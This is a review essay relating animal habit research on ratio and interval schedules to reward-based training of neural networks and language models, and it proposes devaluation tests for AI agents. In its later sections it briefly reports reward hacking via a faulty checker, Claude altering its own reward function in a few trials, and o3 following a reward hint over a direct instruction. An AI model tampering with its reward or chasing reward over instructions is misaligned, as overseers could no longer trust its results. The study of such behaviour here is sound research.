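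### Choosing the more accurate system

In the model Daw, Niv and Dayan present in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, a model-based planning system and a model-free habit system pursue the same reward, and for each action the system with the less uncertain estimate takes control. The model doesn't weigh the effort of thinking against its benefit.

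The planning system makes better use of limited experience, because one new observation can immediately change its estimates for every earlier step. But it has to search through possible consequences, and each step adds error. The habit system learns slowly but doesn't add this error when it recalls a value. Planning therefore controls lever-pressing early in training, and habit takes over later.

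The model also explains why animals stay goal-directed when they learn two actions for two foods. Their experience is spread over more situations, so neither system has much data about each one and planning keeps its advantage. Entering the food tray also remains sensitive to devaluation, because it is only one step from the food and requires less searching than a lever press.

In this model, "uncertainty" means not knowing the probability of reward. A rat that knows for sure that half of its presses are rewarded has no uncertainty about their value, even though it can't predict whether a given press will be rewarded. An interval schedule therefore doesn't favour either system just because rewards arrive at random.

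The simulations use separate trials rather than ratio and interval schedules, and it isn't clear what the model would predict for these schedules. A rat that tracks the time since its last press has more situations to learn about on an interval schedule, which should favour planning. If it also has to look further ahead, the extra planning errors should favour habit. The flat feedback function has no direct effect, because the model compares how accurate the two estimates are, not how much reward depends on the choice.

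Dezfouli and Balleine raise a different objection. A stored value should change quickly when pressing starts to delay food (omission), because every press then brings a worse result than expected. But in an experiment with 32 rats, those that had earned 360 sugar rewards pressed no less under omission than yoked rats whose presses did not affect food delivery. Rats that had earned 120 rewards did press less. Slower learning after long practice could explain why the 360-reward rats did not adjust to omission, but not why habits fail to respond to devaluation, because the devaluation test gives the habit system no new value to learn from.

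### Habits that don't store values

In Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's 2019 model, habits don't involve values. A habit strengthens whenever the animal performs the action, whether or not a reward follows. A separate goal-directed system learns what each action leads to, and an arbiter gives that system more weight when the expected reward depends more on which action the animal takes. The arbiter also gives habits more weight as they strengthen.

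This is the clearest link between contingency and control in any of these models. If a rat compares only different speeds of pressing, contingency is high on the ratio schedule and low on the interval schedule. But if the rat also compares pressing with not pressing, contingency is high on both. To distinguish the schedules, the model has to give little weight to not pressing, which is reasonable if the rat rarely stops.

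Perez and Dickinson's complaint that the model needs arbitrary assumptions is partly fair. The model assumes the arbiter's rule without showing that an animal would earn more by following it. But Perez and Dickinson also assume that goal-directed strength follows the correlation between presses and pellets, so neither model shows that it is rational for control to depend on contingency.

*Dopamine role in learning and action inference* suggests another way schedules could affect whether habit controls behavior. The goal-directed component of its model assumes that reward rises linearly with how intensely the animal acts, which is true on a ratio schedule but not on an interval schedule. An animal with this assumption would predict its rewards badly on an interval schedule, which could leave habit in control even where accurate predictions would have been useful.

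### Simple defaults

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, argue that habits are useful because simple rules carry over to new tasks. Their artificial learner has two neural networks. One produces a default policy and the other a control policy, which always determines the action. Training maximises

E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

Here E[R] is expected reward, L(π₀) is the complexity of the default policy, and L(π|π₀) is how far the control policy departs from it. The weight λ sets how much both count against reward. The default policy comes to capture frequent behaviour in a simple form, and the learner departs from it only when the extra reward is large enough. In a navigation task, learners trained this way adapted to new goals faster than learners trained without the complexity penalty.

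They also tested persistence after practice, using Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's task. Pressing paid 1 unit half the time, and doing something else always paid 0.1. After between 100 and 2,000 trials, pressing stopped paying and the alternative paid an average of 0.6. The longer the learner had trained, the more it kept pressing after 750 trials under the new rule. (In the version that Moskovitz and colleagues call contingency degradation, pressing stopped paying and the alternative still paid 0.1, which is really extinction.)

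A small calculation shows how practice can have this effect. With the default held fixed, the best control policy multiplies each action's default probability by e^(R/α) and rescales the results to add up to 1. R is the action's expected reward, and α is the penalty for departing from the default, set to 0.1 in this simulation. If the default is to press 90% of the time, the best policy under the new rule presses only 2% of the time. If practice has raised the default to 99.9%, the best policy still presses 71% of the time. The rewards are the same in both cases, but overriding the stronger default incurs a much larger penalty.

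Moskovitz and colleagues' account of habits as simple defaults gives no clear reason for interval schedules to produce more habits than ratio schedules. If two rats trained on different schedules have equally strong defaults, they gain equally by stopping when food becomes worthless. The default for pressing fast might even become stronger on a ratio schedule, where fast pressing is more clearly the better choice. Moskovitz and colleagues did not compare the schedules, and their main claim, that simple defaults help on average, doesn't depend on the feedback function.

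### Habits without an arbiter

Habits may not result from weighing costs and benefits. Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, simulate a learner with a single system. It sums the rewards predicted over the next few steps and adds a stored estimate of all later reward. The number of steps and the learning rates are fixed, and no mechanism chooses between planning and habit.

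The learner quickly learns that pressing leads to food, but its stored estimate of long-run reward grows much more slowly. Early in training, the food a few steps ahead accounts for most of the value of pressing, so devaluation has a large effect. As the stored estimate grows, it accounts for more of that value, and devaluation doesn't immediately change it. The effect of devaluation shrank as training increased from 1 to 40 half-hour sessions.

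The result shows that a shift towards habit could be a side effect of learning some things faster than others, rather than an adaptation to low stakes. The learner's limited planning may be a sensible way to save effort, but Okitsu and Sakai fixed the planning depth in advance, so the learner doesn't plan less when planning stops being worthwhile.

They simulated only an RI30 schedule, so their model doesn't yet explain why ratio schedules should protect against habits. Their code is public, and it would be simple to run the same learner on a ratio schedule with the same reward rate. If the learner stayed sensitive to devaluation for longer on the ratio schedule, slow value learning could explain the difference without the learner judging whether deliberation is worthwhile. If it didn't, the model would need some other way for the schedule to influence what the learner stores.

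## Ratio-like and interval-like rewards in machine reinforcement learning

Researchers can work out exactly how contingency, delay and the feedback function affect what a machine learns, because they write its learning rule themselves. With a rat, they have to infer the rule from its behavior.

### How reward trains a policy

A policy gives each available action a probability in each situation. In a modern system, a neural network produces these probabilities, and its adjustable numbers, or parameters, determine what they are. A common way to train it is the policy gradient. The training program lets the network act, records the reward, and changes the parameters:

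change = η × reward × (the direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

Here η is the learning rate. Over many actions, these changes tend to raise the average reward. Programs usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward so far, from each reward, so that actions become more likely when their results are better than usual and less likely when they are worse. This makes the changes less noisy without altering their average direction.

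The rule resembles Thorndike's stimulus-response bond more closely than a stored Q value does, because reward changes the tendency to act and the rule keeps no record of what the reward was.

### Common reward structures as schedules

Designers reward machine learners in several ways, which roughly correspond to schedules:

| Reward | Effect of acting twice as often | Closest schedule |
|---|---|---|
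| One point per solved task | Twice the reward | Ratio |
| A game item that reappears 30 seconds after a player takes it | Hardly any extra, if the player already checks often | Fixed interval |
| An ability with a cooldown, which works again only after a set time | Hardly any extra, if the player already tries often | Fixed interval |
| A score with a cap | Twice the reward below the cap, nothing extra above it | Ratio, then no reward |
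| One reward at the end of a long task | Twice the reward, but late | Ratio with a delay |

A capped score has a flat feedback function only once the player reaches the cap. It never rewards waiting, unlike an item that reappears, which the player is more likely to find on a later visit.

A language model trained on mathematics problems is rewarded for each problem it solves. The training program fixes the number of problems and the number of answers it collects to each, so the model can change how it answers but not how often. A software agent that has an hour to finish as many tasks as it can is more like a rat on a ratio schedule, because it can vary its response rate.

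### Deriving the link to contingency

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses whether to press, and presses with probability p. A single parameter z sets this probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). What follows is a derivation from the policy-gradient rule, not an experimental result:

1. A reward after a press raises z in proportion to 1 − p.
2. A reward after not pressing lowers z in proportion to p.
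3. The learner presses with probability p and is then rewarded with probability P(O|A), so presses contribute p(1 − p)P(O|A) on average.
4. It doesn't press with probability 1 − p, which contributes −p(1 − p)P(O|no A).

Adding the two contributions gives

average change in z ∝ p(1 − p)ΔP

Free reward therefore has no effect on z on average. In one of Hammond's conditions, a reward has a 5% chance of arriving in every second, with or without a press. If the learner presses in a third of the seconds, then in 300 seconds it gets about five rewards after presses and about ten after not pressing. Each of the five raises z by 2/3 of a unit and each of the ten lowers it by 1/3, so the changes cancel out.

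The learner's behaviour depends on ΔP even though it neither calculates ΔP nor represents the outcome. This is another reason not to treat sensitivity to contingency as proof of a belief about it. When free reward brings ΔP to zero, rats press less, but the learner's average tendency to press stays the same. The learner would press less only if pressing were penalised or ΔP became negative. Even then, z would change about 25 times more slowly in a learner that presses 99% of the time than in one that presses half the time, because p(1 − p) is 0.0099 instead of 0.25.

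### Comparing answers to the same question

A popular method for training language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a checking program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, set out, each answer then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

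Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If the checker gives every answer in a group the same reward, because all are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance that a model's answers to a problem are all correct or all incorrect as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem and G is the number of answers. With eight answers, this is under 1% for a problem that the model solves half the time, 43% for one it solves 90% of the time, and 92% for one it solves 99% of the time. To avoid such groups of answers, *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that keeps sampling until it has enough problems with both correct and incorrect answers.

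In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers trained only on 190 problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, leaving mainly a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

The derivation for a single choice carries over if "answering correctly" is the action. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe a checker that sometimes rewards wrong answers and sometimes rejects right ones. Subtracting the group average removes the reward that comes regardless of correctness. The remaining signal is proportional to the chance of reward for a correct answer minus the chance for an incorrect one, which is ΔP. (Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales it.)

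Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate*, tested this by making a checker err at random. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python programming problems, with five runs per condition. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| Chance of reward, correct program | Chance of reward, incorrect program | ΔP | Solved after training |
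|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of ΔP correctly predicts whether the model got better or worse, but its size doesn't fully explain the results, because the two conditions with a ΔP of 0.3 gave different results. Rad and colleagues link this difference to their formula for late training. However, that formula predicts faster progress when the checker never rejects a correct program, and the condition with such a checker did worse. A more likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives rare rewards more weight.

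A single ΔP for correctness can also hide a stronger contingency. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) warns that ΔP and the overall error rate fail to predict what happens when a checker errs systematically. In one of its experiments, which Gupta and Joshi review, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When a similar trigger earned the false reward only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Each thing a model can do has its own ΔP, and training strengthens whatever raises the chance of reward, including behaviour the designer never had in mind. (What trained systems turn out to pursue is a separate question.)

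### How far ahead the learner assigns credit

The single-choice derivation covers only the reward that directly follows an action. A designer must also decide how much credit an action gets for later rewards. Carvalho and colleagues describe the usual method, discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by a number below 1 for each further step into the future.

Whether a learner can tell a ratio schedule from an interval schedule depends on which rewards it credits to a press and whether it can track the time since its last press. Suppose it presses 30 times a minute at random moments. Each press has a 1/31 chance of earning a pellet on RI60, a random-interval schedule that makes a pellet available after 60 seconds on average. The chance is the same on a ratio schedule that rewards 1 press in 31 on average. If the learner credits a press only with its immediate reward and can't track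 the time since its last press, it can't tell the two schedules apart at that rate.

They differ once later rewards count. Adding one press has no effect on later presses on the ratio schedule, so the extra press is worth 1/31 of a pellet. On the interval schedule, the value follows from a short derivation:

1. The extra press finds a pellet waiting with a chance of 1/31.
2. Without it, the next regular press would have collected the same pellet, on average 1/30 of a minute later.
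3. The extra press therefore only starts the wait for the following pellet 1/30 of a minute sooner.
4. At 30/31 pellets a minute, that time is worth 1/31 of a pellet.

The extra press is worth 1/31 × 1/31, or 1/961 of a pellet, which is the slope of the feedback function at that speed.

Discounting gives values in between. If a reward's weight falls to 37% after h minutes, the same reasoning makes the extra press on the interval schedule worth (1/31) × (h + 1)/(31h + 1):

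| Time for a reward's weight to fall to 37% | Extra press, RI60 | Extra press, ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Only immediate reward counts | 1/31 | 1/31 |
| 2 seconds | 1/61 | 1/31 |
| 10 seconds | 1/164 | 1/31 |
| 1 minute | 1/496 | 1/31 |
| No discounting | 1/961 | 1/31 |

A learner that looks ahead only about ten seconds would value the extra press five times more on the ratio schedule. Unlike the simulated rats in the rate-correlation theory, it doesn't need a memory of several minutes, but it does need enough experience to estimate such small values.

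A short horizon can waste a lot of effort on an interval schedule. Suppose again that the effort of each press offsets 0.01 pellets of reward. On RI60, a learner that credits only immediate reward speeds up until it reaches 99 presses a minute, when the average press yields just enough to offset its effort. The learner then gets 0.99 pellets a minute, but its effort offsets all of that, so its net gain is zero. A learner that counts all future rewards stops at the best speed, nine presses a minute, for a net gain of 0.81 pellets a minute. On the ratio schedule, both learners would press as fast as they could.

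In simulations by Niv and colleagues, a learner that maximised its long-run average reward pressed considerably more slowly on an interval schedule than on a ratio schedule with matched reward times. They report that a version that discounted future rewards gave the same qualitative results. The learner also tracked the time since its last press, so it could benefit from pausing when pauses were rewarded.

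### One reward at the end of a long task

A language model produces an answer as a series of tokens (words or parts of words), and the checker scores only the finished answer. Chen and colleagues point out that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the first token gets as much credit as the last, however long the answer is.

Delay therefore causes different problems for such a model than for a rat. A rat that gets a pellet 20 seconds late may not know which press earned it, and may associate the food with the chamber. But the training program records which answer earned which reward. Comparing answers to the same question also removes the effect of the question, so credit goes to the answer rather than the setting.

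The program rewards the answer as a whole, without identifying which part mattered. Suppose an answer is 4,000 tokens long and one early decision made it correct. Every other token gets the same push as that decision, including the tokens of a stray remark that happened to appear in more correct answers than incorrect ones. By the same derivation as before, the average push on each decision depends on how much that decision changes the chance of the final reward, so irrelevant pushes cancel out over many answers. In a small sample they don't, and the model can pick up habits of phrasing by chance.

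Discounting would give more credit to tokens near the end of the answer, where the reward comes. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, the first of 4,096 tokens would get under 2% of the last token's credit. A designer who wants an agent to plan early in a long task therefore has to discount very little or reward intermediate steps.

### Random rewards that raised scores

If the checker tosses a coin, ΔP is zero, and the derivation implies that the model should learn nothing on average. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that coin-toss rewards greatly improved the mathematics scores of some language models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, which scored 49.4% before training on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems.

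| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The model still made large gains when the chance of a random reward was changed to 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, though at different speeds. With no rewards, the model didn't change.

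The coin-toss condition acts as a yoked control. In this comparison, rewarding correct answers produced a 29-point gain, only about eight points more than chance rewards did, so only that difference can be credited to correctness.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO updates the model several times from each batch of answers, and clipping removes the incentive to make a token more likely once its probability has risen by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with a 50% probability can rise to 60%, but one with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random.

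Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. After training with random rewards, it did so in over 90%. Before training, 61% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28% of those without. Telling the model to begin by solving the problem in Python raised its score by 15 points without any training, which is good evidence that using code helped. But if both accuracies had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code to 95% would have added only about ten points. The rest of the 21-point gain from random rewards needs another explanation, and Shao and colleagues suggest that the model also repeated itself less.

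Random rewards mostly failed on models from other families, with Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models improving little or getting worse. A smaller Qwen mathematics model improved more slowly. Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards not based on the correct answer changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition set written after the models' training data cutoff.

### Replies to the clipping explanation

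One reply is that the Qwen models had seen the test problems before. In *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated calculation problems that it could not have memorised. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but with random rewards its gains were unstable and at best marginal. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internal workings of Qwen models and argues that training with spurious rewards activates shortcuts for retrieving stored answers.

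Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores reported in several papers because they found discrepancies with official or standardised results. If a model's score before training is too low because of a poor prompt, training can seem to improve reasoning when it only helps the model handle the prompt. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was so sensitive to prompts that adding meaningless placeholder text could raise its score.

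Chen and colleagues dispute the role of clipping. When they trained the same model with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, found that runs without clipping varied widely and showed no robust gain. Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But a small bias could still matter if it keeps pushing the same way, because with random rewards the ordinary signal changes direction each time and tends to cancel out. The runs without clipping are therefore better evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation than the calculation is.

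Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen mathematics models. Without clipping, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 as its updates grew too large. They argue that strong models benefit because random rewards do less "damage" when most answers are already right. But they define damage as the amount of useful signal missing from the random rewards. Because the average push towards correct answers is zero for strong and weak models alike, the argument can explain why strong models are more stable but not why they improve.

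*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a broader explanation. If a model can already produce useful behaviour in response to a prompt, some sequences of random updates will reinforce that behaviour by chance. In one test, researchers trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, although neither input contained a real problem.

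The derivation predicts that coin-toss rewards produce an average change of zero, but individual runs can still produce large changes, and clipping breaks the derivation's assumptions. Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points from coin-toss rewards across five runs with clipping on, so the large gains are not a general property of GRPO. They seem to depend on what the model could already do. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* likewise says that the gains may not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

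### How trained networks differ from rats

Rats appear to have a goal-directed system, which learns what their actions produce, alongside a system that forms habits. The policy-gradient rule only changes how likely each action is and doesn't include a separate goal-directed system. A large network trained with this rule might still learn to predict outcomes because doing so helps it earn reward.

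A rat's session is continuous, so the rat can respond faster or slower and experience how that affects its rewards. Language models usually train in separate episodes, and the training program fixes how many there are. Generating several answers to the same prompt allows direct comparisons between them, which a rat never gets because it can't return to the same moment and try again.

Networks also have no hunger to change what an outcome is worth to them. The reward is a number that the program uses during training, and the network often doesn't receive it as an input. If it doesn't, changing that number after training ends can't affect what the network does. A devaluation test would therefore need a network that gets information about what each outcome is currently worth, as a rat does from hunger. Niv and colleagues' simulations of hunger were not such a test, because they recalculated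 the best behaviour for each level of hunger instead of starting from a policy that the learner already had.

No published experiment seems to have trained neural networks on matched ratio and interval schedules and then devalued the reward. The closest is a study by Moskovitz and colleagues of persistence after practice. Removing the network that held the default policy reduced the persistence, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum reduces habits in rats. But the persistence came from a built-in penalty for departing from the default policy, so the result doesn't show that ordinary reward training produces persistence.

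*Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) describes networks that learned to reproduce time intervals. Networks with memory tracked time internally, while networks without it used their own movements to keep time. An agent on an interval schedule could therefore learn when to wait, and so respond more slowly for reasons unrelated to habit. A regulated-probability schedule would give a cleaner comparison with a ratio schedule because it makes waiting much less useful.

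## Whether loosely coupled reward yields habit-like AI

Without an experiment on trained networks, the case for expecting habits in AI has to start from animals. It goes like this:

1. Animals form habits more readily when reward depends only loosely on what they do.
2. The loose dependence causes the habits, rather than something else about those schedules.
3. The same cause operates when reward trains a machine.
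4. Some AI training ties reward only loosely to what the system does.
5. So that training tends to produce systems that carry out habits instead of pursuing goals.

Animal experiments support the claim about schedules fairly well. In the 1983 comparisons, only the rats trained on ratio schedules pressed less for a devalued food. But this difference does not always appear. A recent experiment with 41 mice did not find it, and rats have formed habits on a ratio schedule when the lever's arrival signalled each trial.

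It is less clear that the loose dependence of reward on responding causes the habits. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Reed, in which students on an interval schedule became sensitive to devaluation once he added a ratio-like feedback function. However, when Garr and colleagues varied the correlation between pressing and food in rats on interval schedules, the rats' sensitivity to devaluation did not change.

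AI training sometimes ties reward loosely to behaviour, as when game items reappear on a timer or a faulty checker rewards many wrong programs. But most designers try to avoid faulty checkers, and rewarding a language model for each solved problem is close to a ratio schedule. The evidence that loose coupling produces habits comes from interval schedules, which resemble the timed game items and still require a response for every reward. A faulty checker is more like contingency degradation, in which some rewards come without the response, so the evidence doesn't automatically apply to it.

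### What loose coupling does to a network

The step from animals to machines is the weakest part of the argument. In its favour, the policy-gradient rule responds to contingency, since its average update towards an action is proportional to ΔP. But a smaller ΔP only shrinks that update. In Perez and Dickinson's model of rats, a low correlation weakens goal-directed control while rewarded presses keep strengthening the habit. The policy gradient has no separate habit system that keeps learning when contingency is weak. Loosely coupled reward should therefore leave a network undertrained and close to its starting point rather than habitual.

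A language model has learned about actions and their consequences from text before it receives any reward, and this starting point matters. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simple simulation to argue that the strategy a model ends up with after reinforcement learning can depend on which strategies it tries first. Two models that start with different strategies could therefore respond differently to the same reinforcement schedule.

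Loose coupling might still produce something like a habit by reducing the benefit of learning an outcome's value. Suppose an action raises the chance of an outcome by ΔP, and a display shows whether the outcome is worth +1 or −1 in each episode, with each value occurring half the time. A network that always acts averages zero, as does one that never acts. A network that acts only when the display shows +1 averages ΔP/2 per decision, so the benefit of using the display shrinks as ΔP falls.

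Using the display gains 0.4 per decision when ΔP is 0.8, but only 0.025 when ΔP is 0.05. If training also penalises complexity, as Moskovitz and colleagues' method does, and using the display incurs a penalty of 0.1, only the tightly coupled network should learn to use it.

This calculation is the best support for extending the animal result to machines, but it applies to free rewards, not to interval schedules. On an interval schedule, a learner that stops pressing stops getting the outcome, so using the display is worth as much as on a ratio schedule with the same reward rate. If the outcome is worth +1 throughout training, using the display gains nothing, however tight the coupling. A network could then earn the maximum on a ratio schedule without learning to take the outcome's worth into account. Whether training varies what outcomes are worth should therefore matter more than how tightly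 it couples them to actions.

### Pursuing reward, pursuing another outcome, or neither

The contrast between habits and goals also leaves out a difference between two kinds of goal. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot may come to pursue the reward itself, and would then press the button if it could and leave the rubbish. It may instead pursue another outcome, such as rubbish being put away, and would then ignore the button and look for another bin if the usual one was missing. Or it may carry out the trained behaviour without representing any outcome. In that case it would pick up rubbish whenever it saw some and drop it in the bin's usual place, even if the bin was gone.

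In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that such a robot probably wouldn't pursue reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and while the robot is tidying, those computations concern rubbish, not the button. Turner therefore recommends thinking of reward as a "reinforcement schedule" that shapes a network, rather than as its goal. Turner still expects a capable agent to pursue something that went along with reward in training, such as putting rubbish away, so the argument doesn't support habit-like AI.

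The online forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern's counterargument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A simple training rule can also produce a network that plans and learns, so the rule alone doesn't determine what the network pursues. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's claims to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. These still include common ways of training language models.

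In a later post on the website TurnTrout, Turner withdrew one of the original arguments. That argument depended on a system not knowing about reward early in training, but language models already understand the concept when reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen reasoning about reward. Turner still doubts that ordinary training will produce a system that mainly pursues reward, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That is good evidence about tampering, but a model can also choose its answers to get reward without tampering.

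One set of tests suggests that some models do something like this. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different training stages. The prompts contained a direct instruction and a hint that an odd number would earn reward. Late in the reinforcement learning that built its capabilities, the model often followed the hint over the instruction. It also did this, and more often as training went on, when the hint mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not when it mentioned a "cost" or "loss".

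A fixed tendency to follow obvious hints wouldn't produce that difference. The model's answer depended on what the prompt implied an odd number was worth, so it's hard to call the behavior a habit. But the tests couldn't establish whether the model pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### A devaluation test for a machine

A devaluation test on a machine checks whether the system still acts to get an outcome after that outcome has lost its value. The experimenter freezes the network's weights, devalues the outcome only by giving the system new information, and returns the system to the old situation. The experimenter also has to hide the results of the system's actions during the test, because a network with a memory, or a language model that can reread its earlier steps, can learn from those results even with frozen weights.

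A hypothetical game agent moves between rooms. Each room has a button that delivers gems, a button that delivers coins, and a display showing what gems and coins are worth there. In most rooms the values change from episode to episode, so the agent learns to use the display. In one room, the test room, both values stay at +1 throughout training. After training, the experimenter freezes the agent's weights, and the test room's display then shows that gems are worth −1.

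An agent that uses what it has learned about which button delivers gems should stop pressing that button and keep pressing the other, while an agent with a habit tied to the room should press both as before. The values in the test room have to stay constant during training, or the agent could learn a simple link between a minus sign in that room and the coin button. The gem button should also be on the left in some rooms and on the right in others, so that the agent can't carry over such a link from another room.

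If the agent keeps pressing, the experimenter still has to rule out confusion. Placing a gem and a coin in plain view in the test room would show whether the agent understands the display there. Devaluing the coins instead would show whether any negative number reduces pressing in general. To check whether the agent knows which button delivers gems, the experimenter could make gems unusually valuable and see whether it favours that button.

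An agent could pass the test without planning. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a learner with a successor representation adapts quickly when rewards change but not when the consequences of actions change. In a follow-up test, a signal the agent has learned in other rooms could indicate that the two buttons have swapped outcomes. A planner should then switch buttons, while an agent relying on stored predictions should not.

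A language-model agent can receive the information as a sentence in its prompt. Suppose reinforcement learning has taught a model to handle customer complaints with two tools that have meaningless names, Dax and Wug. Dax puts a complaint in an archive, and Wug emails a summary to a manager. After training, the prompt says that hackers can now read everything in the archive. The prompt must not mention Dax or explain what Dax does, because the model could then stop using the tool just by following the prompt. To adjust, the model has to combine what it learned about Dax in training with the news about the archive.

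Afterwards, the experimenter can ask the model where Dax puts complaints. If it answers correctly but kept using Dax, that is much better evidence of a habit than continued use alone. Running the test both with and without written reasoning would also be useful, because a model, like the overtrained people in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, might show a habit only when it has to act immediately.

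Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid, described in text, towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model collected it in only 17% of runs.

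The key's usefulness strongly affected the model's behaviour but didn't fully determine it. Without the door, about 97% of the model's moves were optimal and 75% of the rest went towards the key, so these detours made up only about 2% of all moves. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. That would be a habit-like influence, but they didn't train it to collect keys, so nobody knows what reinforcement schedule produced the association.

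### An experiment that varies the coupling

The game agent would allow a direct test of the argument from schedules. Experimenters would train three groups of agents, each with a different rule for the gem button in the test room. The first group would work on a ratio schedule, and the second on a regulated-probability interval schedule, which doesn't reward waiting. The third would work on the ratio schedule and also get free gems, which would lower ΔP.

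As in 1983, the experimenters would match the ratio and interval groups once on gems per minute and once on gems per press. They would also vary how many of the other rooms had changing values. The main possibilities predict different results when gems lose their value:

| Possibility | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Loose coupling produces habits | Ratio agents stop pressing for gems, and the other two groups continue |
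| Loose coupling only slows learning | The groups differ early in training, but not once they have learned equally well |
| Changing values produce goal-directed control | Agents trained with many changing values stop, whatever their schedule |

Each training run should count as one subject, as each animal does in an animal experiment. Testing one network in a thousand episodes measures that network's behavior precisely, but doesn't show how often the same training would produce the same result.

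The experimenters also need to know that the test can detect a habit. They could try it on an agent with a habit built in by hand, like the one in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). That agent draws its habits from a set of 571 everyday behaviours and adds a habit's strength to the action's expected value. Devaluing the outcome lowers only the expected value, so a strong enough habit should survive.

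Researchers could run a similar experiment on a language model by giving it a fixed number of steps in each training session to divide between Dax, Wug and waiting. The number of Dax calls per session would then be its response rate, which stays constant in ordinary training on separate problems.

### Planning and goal-directedness in trained networks

The clearest evidence that simple reward training can produce more than habits comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game without being given a model of it. They trained simple classifiers to read from the network's internal activity where the player would move next and which way it would push each box.

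The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes from both ends and sometimes replaced one that wouldn't work. The predictions became more accurate when the player had to wait five steps before its first move, as if the network had used the time to improve its plan.

Bush and colleagues then showed that the plans influenced what the network did, by altering its internal activity to represent a longer route than the one it would have chosen. When they altered the last layer, the player took the longer route in 98.8% of cases, against 27.8% for random alterations of similar size. For the route of a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

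The Sokoban result refutes the idea that a model-free training rule can only produce stimulus-response links. It doesn't show what effect loose coupling has, because a Sokoban player's success depends entirely on its own moves. The targets also never lost their value, so the network might still plan skilfully towards them if it had good reason to avoid them. Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

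Tests on language models have mostly measured effort instead. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score)/(score at full ability − random score)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Everitt and colleagues estimated how tall the towers would be if the model used its full ability, based on how accurately it measured blocks when measuring was its only task. If random towers average 15 cm, full ability would give 18 cm and the model's towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.67, because it achieves 2 of the 3 cm between random performance and full ability.

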